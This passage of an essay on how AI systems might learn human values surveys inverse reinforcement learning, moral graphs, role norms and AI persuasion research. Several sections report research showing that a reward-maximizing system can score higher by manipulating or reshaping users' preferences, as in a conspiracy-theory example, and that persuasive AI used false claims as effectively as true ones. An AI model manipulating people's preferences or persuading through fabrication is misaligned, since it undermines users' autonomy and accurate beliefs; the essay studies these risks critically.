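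In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a program that watches somebody who is still learning to get what they want. In one version, the learner's average shortfall from the best fixed course of action shrinks towards zero, and in another the learner gradually becomes noisily rational, choosing better options more often but still making mistakes. They prove that some methods of inference work in these settings and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible. If Piotr watches a little less television every month and practises the guitar instead, he may have wanted to practise all along and be getting better at acting on that wish. But he may also have come to like the guitar more, and a program that assumes a fixed reward would mistake his new taste for an old one.

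### What a wrong assumption costs

No formula for how people err will ever be exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the formula produces a small error in the inferred values. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) suppose that a person turns rewards into behaviour by one rule while the program assumes another. They measure how far the inferred reward is from the true one, on a scale where zero means that both rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order. They conclude that a very mild error in the assumed rule can produce a very large error in the inferred reward.

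The discount is one of the details a program can get wrong. Suppose Anna gives up a client's lasting trust for a single commission worth 50 to her. If trust is worth *r* a week for ever, its total worth is

r / (1 − γ)

A program that assumes a weekly discount of 0.99 calculates the total as 100*r* and infers that *r* is less than 0.5. If her true discount is 0.95, the total is only 20*r*, so *r* could be almost 2.5. She may care about trust up to five times as much as the program's upper limit implies.

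Skalse and Abate's conclusion concerns the worst case, and typical errors may be smaller. They cite experiments in which Chan and colleagues modelled several known human biases. Wrong models often led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models became more accurate. A better understanding of human psychology would therefore help, though it can't remove the problem.

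The program may also give no sign that anything is wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that when people don't follow the assumed rule, the method still produces a well-defined reward, but it may not be the person's own. More data makes the estimate more precise without bringing it closer to the person's actual reward.

A wrong planner can also make manipulation look like help. If a program treats Piotr as fully rational, it will count whatever an advertisement gets him to buy as something he wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a program could even score higher by changing what people want. Suppose it assigns a small probability to the hypothesis that Piotr's true reward is whatever he pursues after it has influenced him. Its expected score may then be higher if it makes him want something easy to supply than if it gives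 him what he wants now.

### Is there a right answer to find?

On the source view, one row of Piotr's table is correct, and the theorem shows only that his behaviour can't reveal which one. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example of what else might reveal it. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, which only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. She matches his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confident manner that he holds the winning pair. She makes the same move in both cases, although the rewards are exact opposites and her reasoning is different.

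If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to tell which of two versions she was. One estimates her chances from the cards and bets if they are good, while the other estimates them from Bob's behaviour and bets if they are bad. We would have to be sure that the part labelled "chance of winning" does estimate that, and the parts of a brain have no labels. Still, this is the kind of evidence needed to support the source view. The dieting experiments are a modest start, because they measured how much health and taste each contributed to activity in one brain area while people chose.

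On the summary view, there may be nothing further to find. All three readings of Piotr make the same predictions about his evenings in about the same number of words, so Dennett's test for real patterns gives no reason to prefer one. Someone who follows Schwitzgebel can also consider Piotr's feelings, such as whether he feels a pang when he sees the guitar. A pang would make the second reading a better description of him. But a program that observes only his sighs and remarks needs an assumption about how these relate to what he wants, since a planner could also make a contented man sigh.

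The theorem doesn't support either view. It applies even to agents whose goals are undisputed, such as a chess program with the goal of winning written into its code. From the program's moves alone, we couldn't rule out that its goal is to lose and that it is terrible at choosing moves to achieve that. Failing to recover a goal from behaviour is therefore no evidence that the goal doesn't exist. The theorem also doesn't show that people have such goals, since it applies equally well to a planner with no goals.

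### What people assume about one another

Nobody worries that Piotr might hate everything he does. People constantly judge what others want and when others are making a mistake, and these judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to people as much as to machines, so they conclude that people must share some assumptions that don't come from observing behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few of them, with enough data, will let a machine recover people's values.

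Such assumptions could come from shared psychology. If Byrnes is right that people are born with much the same drives, Anna can interpret Piotr partly by imagining herself in his place. She assumes that pain is bad for him, that he usually wants what he makes an effort to get, and that if he says "I wasted another evening", television probably wasn't what he wanted. A program that made the last assumption could use what he says at bedtime to choose between the three readings.

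Borrowing assumptions from people is a good answer to the worry that machines could never learn anything about what people want, but it helps less when people disagree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and a study in which some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other side. A program might decide that Piotr is neglecting his talent if it borrowed its assumptions from his mother, or that he is relaxing after work if it borrowed them from his friends.

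Agreement also doesn't make an assumption true. On the source view, "people regret their mistakes" is a claim about how minds work that everybody could be wrong about in some cases, while on the summary view it is closer to a rule for deciding what to call a mistake. Both sides could build the same program and get the same answer about Piotr, but only on the source view could that answer be false even though everyone who knows him accepts it.

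### Learning how much each value counts

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) show how much a program can recover once it has enough assumptions. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they start with a list of values that matter in some situation. They assume that everyone agrees on what each value means there, and that people differ only in how much weight they give it. The reward for an action is then a weighted sum, like the formula for what Anna's remarks are worth to her.

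They illustrate this with a driver choosing between two routes. A short route through the city scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, while a motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. If efficiency counts twice as much as sustainability to the driver, the totals are

City: (2 × −1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6

Motorway: (2 × −2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4

A driver takes the motorway, although the city route is more efficient and she values efficiency more than what the motorway offers. A program that inferred her priorities only from which value her choice favoured would get them backwards.

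The program first learns what each value means from comparisons, such as which of two routes is more sustainable. It then adjusts the weight given to each value until the weights would produce an agent's observed behaviour. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on simulated firefighters who had to balance professionalism, which meant following good practice, against proximity, which meant saving as many lives as possible even at great risk. They also simulated drivers on a road network based on part of Shanghai, with comfort as a third value.

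When the researchers combined the meanings learned in the first stage with various weights, the program correctly predicted which of two actions a firefighter with those weights would prefer in more than 98% of cases. For drivers choosing between two routes, its predictions were always correct. In the second stage, the program recovered the firefighters' weights to within 0.002. For a firefighter who gave 0.2 to professionalism and 0.8 to proximity, it found 0.201 and 0.800.

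These figures show that the method works when its assumptions hold, as the researchers ensured in the simulation. The firefighters were noisily rational, as the program assumed. The program also had the exact probabilities of their actions, whereas a program watching real people would have only a limited record of what they did. The weights couldn't be negative, so no firefighter could want to be unprofessional. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say they plan to find out how well the model describes people's decisions in real settings.

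With real people, researchers could use a method like this to check whether Anna gives honesty the same weight in shops and with clients, as the source view requires. But they would have to choose the planner before looking at the results. Otherwise a defender of the source view could keep Anna's weights the same everywhere and say that she chooses badly in showrooms, and her behaviour could never prove him wrong.

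## What each view implies for AI systems meant to serve human values

### What current training assumes

Researchers who simulate firefighters choose the firefighters' values, so they can check whether a program has recovered them, but nobody can check a chatbot's picture of Anna's values this way. Developers train chatbots largely on people's ratings of paired answers and on written principles, and both methods involve assumptions about what values are.

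Ratings become a single score for each answer. If Anna rates a tactful answer above a blunt one, training raises the score of tactful answers, whether she was thinking of kindness, skimming because she was tired, or following the instructions for raters. Smart and colleagues found related assumptions throughout alignment research. Of the 94 papers from 2016 to 2024 that they reviewed, 90% treated values as measurable, 87% used some form of utility maximization, and 91% named no particular group whose values a system should follow. They judged that 53% treated values as static, but this figure is a rough guess because the reviewers agreed on that question only about half the time. Some developers have acknowledged the limits of ratings. OpenAI's researchers, quoted by Smart and colleagues, wrote that they had aligned GPT-3 with "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)".

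Written principles leave more to interpretation. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a student who asks a chatbot for the answers to a take-home exam. A model told to be helpful could supply the answers so that the student passes, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. The word "helpful" doesn't settle which is right, so the model falls back on patterns in its training data and may do something different next time.

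The longer documents that developers now publish address part of this problem. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models that explains the reasons for many of its principles and generally favours judgement over fixed rules. It treats reliance on Claude as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out whose instructions take precedence and forbids models from steering users towards an agenda of their own. To follow guidance like this, a model has to estimate what Anna would endorse on reflection, and the four views of values differ on what it should look for.

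### Learning one lasting source

On the source view, an AI system should look for a single, lasting set of priorities in the person it serves. The best data would cover many years and settings and show how she reaches decisions, because the system can't distinguish what she wants from her mistakes by her behaviour alone. An afternoon of ratings is poor material because it may mostly record what mattered to her that afternoon. A system that had learned her priorities could apply them in situations where nobody had observed her. It could also avoid simply acting on a passing mood, for example by questioning a misleading brochure she asks for after a bad month.

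Such a system risks treating real changes as lapses. In the 12-year Dutch panel, most people's priorities lasted, but some people's changed greatly. Even allowing for measurement error, an assistant that learned everyone's priorities at the start and treated them as fixed would have wrongly corrected some people's wishes.

A person's priorities may also have gaps. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that an ordinary reward function ranks every pair of options, including pairs the person cannot compare. Anna, for example, has never decided whether honesty or kindness comes first when a widow asks about her late husband's tiles. One alternative they list is to give each option a range of scores. Suppose an honest answer scores between 4 and 8 for Anna and a kind lie scores between 5 and 6. The ranges overlap, so the assistant should ask her.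 A program that kept only the midpoints, 6 and 5.5, would choose the honest answer without asking.

### Combining partial preferences

If values are many learned parts, a designer needs to know what triggers each part and how strong it is. That takes data from deliberately varied situations, because the behavior a system records reflects only the parts that its setting triggers. A shopping app that Anna uses late in the evening, when she wants distraction, will collect a lot of data about that want and almost none about her honesty.

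Stuart Armstrong proposed a method in 2019 that suits this view fairly well. He starts from "partial preferences", the judgements people make inside their mental models of the world. For example, Anna pictures a couple cooking happily in their new kitchen, then pictures them discovering that she misled them, and feels that the second scene is worse. Her judgement covers one difference between the two scenes and implies nothing about the rest of her life.

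In Armstrong's plan, a program would collect many such judgements, along with Anna's preferences about her own preferences, such as a wish to care less about commission. It would use these higher-level preferences to adjust the weight of the others, combine everything into one ranking, and extend that ranking to situations she has never considered. Where she has no opinion yet, the program could ask her a brief hypothetical question and count her answer. Armstrong is wary of long chains of hypotheticals because they could lead people far from their original opinions. He aims for an adequate result that avoids disasters and doesn't claim that the method would find the one true account of anybody's values.

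The result depends on how the program combines a person's partial preferences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anna's wish not to mislead a couple has a strength of 4 and her wish for the commission has a strength of 5. She also wishes she cared less about commission. If this higher-level wish halves the weight of the commission, honesty outweighs it by 4 to 2.5. If the program instead adds the wish to honesty's side with a strength of 0.5, the commission outweighs honesty by 5 to 4.5. If Anna has no opinion about which method is right, the designer has to choose. Nobody can yet read partial preferences from a brain, so a program would also have to infer them from what people say, write and do.

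### Relying less on values

A designer who holds the summary view has the more modest task of predicting what Anna will choose or approve of in the situations where she will use the system. The data should come from those situations, because a summary of what she does in shops may not describe what she does in the showroom. The designer should also test the system in settings that weren't part of its training, and have it hand decisions back to Anna when a case looks unfamiliar.

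Turchin goes further and recommends replacing the idea of human values with something better, or at least using it very cautiously. He also wants more attention given to safety approaches that don't depend on the idea, such as limiting what AI systems can do, confining them, and building models of whole human brains.

Limits and confinement are sensible under every view, because they reduce the harm a system can do when its model of people is wrong. But they don't determine what a confined assistant should write when Anna asks for help with a brochure. A model of her whole brain might answer as she would, without anyone having to separate her values from the rest of her mind. It would also reproduce her tiredness, habits and flattery, so someone would still have to decide which of its answers to act on.

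### Interviews and the moral graph

If values are commitments, it makes sense to ask people which standards they try to live by. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) built a process for doing this in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as the criteria people use in choosing, excluding those that are merely instrumental. When someone picks a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend, "it's open" is a practical requirement, while "we can talk intimately there" expresses something she cares about.

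Each value is recorded on a card that lists what a person pays attention to when choosing. A single word can produce several cards, so Anna and Piotr could both say "honesty" and end up with different ones. One card for honesty is about matching a claim to the strength of the evidence, another is about wording things so the listener won't misunderstand, and a third is about speaking in a way that feels true to oneself even when it is risky.

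Klingefjord and colleagues tried the process with 500 Americans, chosen to match the population in age, sex and politics. Each participant picked one of three questions a chatbot might get, from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son wouldn't do his homework, or a user who wanted to know what weapons the 6 January rioters had used. A GPT-4 chatbot then asked what an AI system should consider in its reply. If a participant offered a slogan, the chatbot could ask what good thing the slogan protected, when the participant had lived by it, or whom they admired for doing so. It checked that these considerations mattered for their own sake and drafted a card, which the participant could edit. Even people who began with "Abortion is murder" could reach a card this way, and 97% of all participants did.

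Next, GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who had moved from one value to another, and participants said whether the person in each story had become wiser. Becoming wiser here means that the new value makes the old one unnecessary, either by clarifying what was important about the old one or by balancing it with something else that matters. Where most participants agreed that the person had become wiser, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one for that kind of situation. The resulting map, which they call a moral graph, had 85 values and 100 arrows.

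To find the leading values, the researchers used PageRank, the method Google developed for ranking web pages. A value ranks high if people judge it wiser than other high-ranking values. If people judge A wiser than B, and D wiser than A, both judgements raise D's score. The researchers hoped this would give weight to experience without anyone having to appoint experts, and they found one encouraging case. Among participants who had considered or had an abortion, the most common value was "informed autonomy". It rose in the ranking as more people took part, but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. This is only one value in one scenario, and it came up in 22% of 60 conversations.

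Participants liked the process, which took a median of 15 minutes. Of those who took part, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair position, even if others had judged a different value wiser. Many said they came away with a clearer idea of what mattered to them.

These ratings are good evidence that people found the process acceptable, but weak evidence that the cards describe values they already held. In experiments on choice blindness, many people defended moral opinions that were the reverse of their own, so participants might also endorse a well-written card that misdescribed their values. Researchers could test this by changing one criterion on some cards and seeing who objects, and by repeating the interviews months later with a different chatbot. The stories need a similar test, because GPT-4 wrote them to make each change look like a gain in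 wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. Researchers could show participants a story in which somebody changes in the opposite direction, and keep an arrow only if most people reject that story.

When participants chose which values would be wise to apply to their question, they picked cards written for other questions about as often as cards written for their own (38.3% and 38.2% of the times they saw one). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values carry over to new situations. It could also mean that the cards are so agreeable that they seem to suit almost any question.

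Edelman and colleagues extend this approach to what they call thick models of value, which include a theory of what can count as a value. They describe four ways to do this. A model can restrict what values are about, as the cards do. It can require a link to real practices, so that a rule counts as a norm only if a community accepts it or uses it to cooperate. It can check whether a value is useful across many people and times, as honesty tends to be. Or it can accept a new value only if the new value improves on an old one, for instance by correcting an omission. They imagine an assistant that, when a user mentions health, finds out that she wants vitality and joy, where a cruder system would have tried to lengthen her life.

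Proponents admit that thick models are "still mostly theoretical". The extra structure also lets designers decide what doesn't count as a value. A chatbot interviewing Anna about her work might discard her commission as only a means to something else. A more patient interviewer might discover that the money pays for her mother's care, and that would belong on a values card.

### Norms for a role

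An assistant may not need a theory of Anna to behave well in her showroom. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, and that everyone with a stake in a role should help negotiate its standards. They doubt that satisfying preferences is the right aim even for a system that serves one person, because a person's preferences change and can conflict across contexts.

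Suppose Anna's employer gives its staff a program that drafts messages to clients. Sellers, clients and manufacturers could agree that the program must never describe a worktop as heatproof when the worktop isn't, and must mention any crack it has information about. The program could follow these rules whether Anna's honesty is an inner source, a summary or a learned part of her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general-purpose assistant be held to the ideal of a good assistant.

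This proposal is closest to the commitment view, since people make norms and hold one another to them. It would draw more on laws, professional codes and negotiations than on records of individual choices. It could fail if powerful groups dominate the negotiation, or if the accepted norms of a role are poor. Many salespeople, for example, would agree that flattery is harmless. The role of general-purpose assistant is also new, so it lacks the long experience behind the norms for doctors. Any plausible norm for it will include something like "respect the user's considered wishes", so the assistant will still sometimes have to work out what those wishes are.

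### When the system changes the person

Because people partly construct preferences while they answer, a system that asks what they value will also influence what they value. The order of the questions, the examples and the draft of a values card can all have an effect. The influence continues once the person starts using the system. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a program can sometimes score higher by changing what people want.

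Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. The usual model has one reward function that stays the same whatever the system does. In theirs, each person has a state that includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change that state, and the reward for an action depends on the state of whoever is judging it.

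In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. As he is now, Bob rates being shown them at −100. Once he has seen them he becomes a believer, and he then rates each further showing at 100. If doing nothing is always worth 0, and the system shows him conspiracy theories *n* times in a row, the total according to Bob as he is at each step is

−100 + 100 × (*n* − 1) = 100 × (*n* − 2)

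This is positive whenever *n* is greater than 2, so a system that maximizes it will convert him. The table gives the totals for five steps.

| Who judges every step | Conspiracy theories | Nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at that step | 300 | 0 |
| Bob before he became a believer | −500 | 0 |
| Bob as a believer | 500 | 0 |

Carroll and colleagues argue that systems that recommend videos or posts come closest to the first row when they learn to maximize clicks over time, because each click comes from the person as she is at that moment. A system that learns someone's preferences once and then pursues them avoids converting Bob if it learns his preferences early enough. But if he is already a believer by then, it will keep recommending conspiracy theories and he will remain a believer. They call this reward lock-in. They compared eight objectives for a system that can influence people,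 and found that each either encouraged unwanted influence or was too cautious to be practical. One of the cautious objectives permits only behaviour that is at least as good as doing nothing according to every version of the person. Because doing nothing always meets that standard, the system might rarely act.

We can't tell good influence from bad from the numbers alone. If the system played Bob operas, which he hated at first and then came to love, the table could be the same, and many people would be glad for him. On the source view, we can try to tell the two cases apart by asking whether Bob's lasting priorities changed or whether false beliefs are now hiding them. Someone who takes values to be commitments can ask whether he changed his mind for reasons he would still accept if he knew how the system had chosen what to show him. On the stronger summary view, Bob has no underlying values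 to appeal to, so a designer who holds it would have to decide openly which kinds of influence to allow.

### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will inevitably change what people want, and try to govern how. They see preferences as having several layers, from momentary wants through goals and identity to abstract values, all of which change over time and take shape partly through interaction. A system should try to improve the person's well-being, but only within five limits:

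1. It shouldn't cause too much conflict between the layers, for example by feeding a craving that undermines a long-term plan.
2. The person should still approve of what happened when she looks back at the end.
3. Her preferences shouldn't move too far from where they would have gone under some baseline, such as minimal intervention or, for a student, a human tutor.
4. Her factual beliefs shouldn't become less accurate.
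5. When the system is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

Bob's conversion shows why one limit isn't enough. The second limit would allow it, because Bob ends up delighted with his conspiracy theories. The third would probably rule it out, and so would the fourth if the theories are false.

The third limit is the hardest to set. Suppose Anna's weight on honesty would have stayed at 0.60 without an assistant, but with one it falls to 0.58, 0.56 and 0.54 over three weeks. The gaps of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06 add up to 0.12, which counts against a total allowance. Kanwal and Tran also want to limit the speed of change, but their formula instead caps the size of the gap at each moment. A cap of 0.05 would block this slow drift in the third week, yet permit a sudden drop to 0.55 in the first. An assistant that helps a smoker quit also moves her preferences far from where they would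 have been without it, and Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline of no intervention doesn't suit addiction. They have only sketched the problem and have not tested their approach on people, so nobody yet knows whether a system could measure these quantities well enough to respect the limits.

### How persuasive AI systems are

Recent experiments provide evidence that AI systems can have this influence. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with an AI system or a human persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had picked the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and could win cash prizes. These debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral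 subject did. The AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. In a separate experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and an AI system raised about 15p more per person than canvassers from a firm that had fundraised for the charity.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they give. The systems wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI system to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how far opinions moved, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants mostly could not tell which persuaders had made things up.

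Most of the effect faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, a remainder that could be due to chance. Still, a typical conversation had lasted only 14 minutes, and some people talk to chatbots every day. If the lasting effects added up, ten conversations on one subject would move a person by 19 points, but the experiments don't show whether effects accumulate this way.

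These were opinions about policies, which can change while values stay the same. Someone who learns that a tax would help poor families may come to support it because she already cared about them. The researchers also told the systems to persuade, so the results show what AI systems can do, not what an ordinary assistant does unasked. But a chatbot that interviews people about abortion, or writes stories about becoming wiser, may have the same ability to persuade. Anyone who builds a moral graph should therefore check whether a different chatbot, or a human interviewer, would produce the same one.

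### Wants that nearly everyone shares

The things people most want from an AI system are stable enough that doubts about values can seem exaggerated. Nearly everyone, in nearly all circumstances, wants not to be injured, poisoned or robbed. People want this at home and at work, in their twenties and their seventies, and however a researcher words the question. "People don't want to be injured" is true as a summary even if no single inner source explains it. A designer can therefore firmly require a system to prevent such harms without first deciding what values are. These harms include many of the worst things an AI system could do, so this is a good reply to anyone who concludes from unstable preferences that a machine has nothing to learn.

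Even these wants have exceptions. Patients agree to surgery and boxers agree to fight, so a system has to recognize consent, including whether somebody talked the person into it. People also accept small risks of injury in exchange for other things. Suppose a faster route home saves ten minutes and adds a one-in-ten-million chance of a crash. The shared wish to avoid crashes doesn't settle which route to take, and a system that refused all such risks would never let anyone drive. The choice depends on how much of one good a person would give up for another, which people often work out only when asked. When the driver gains the ten minutes and a pedestrian bears part of the risk, the system also has to weigh the driver's interests against the pedestrian's.

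Much of what people ask of an assistant has little to do with injury. None of the three questions in the moral graph study is mainly about injury, nor is most of what Anna would ask. For example, the wish not to be hurt won't help her assistant decide what to write to the widow about her husband's tiles.
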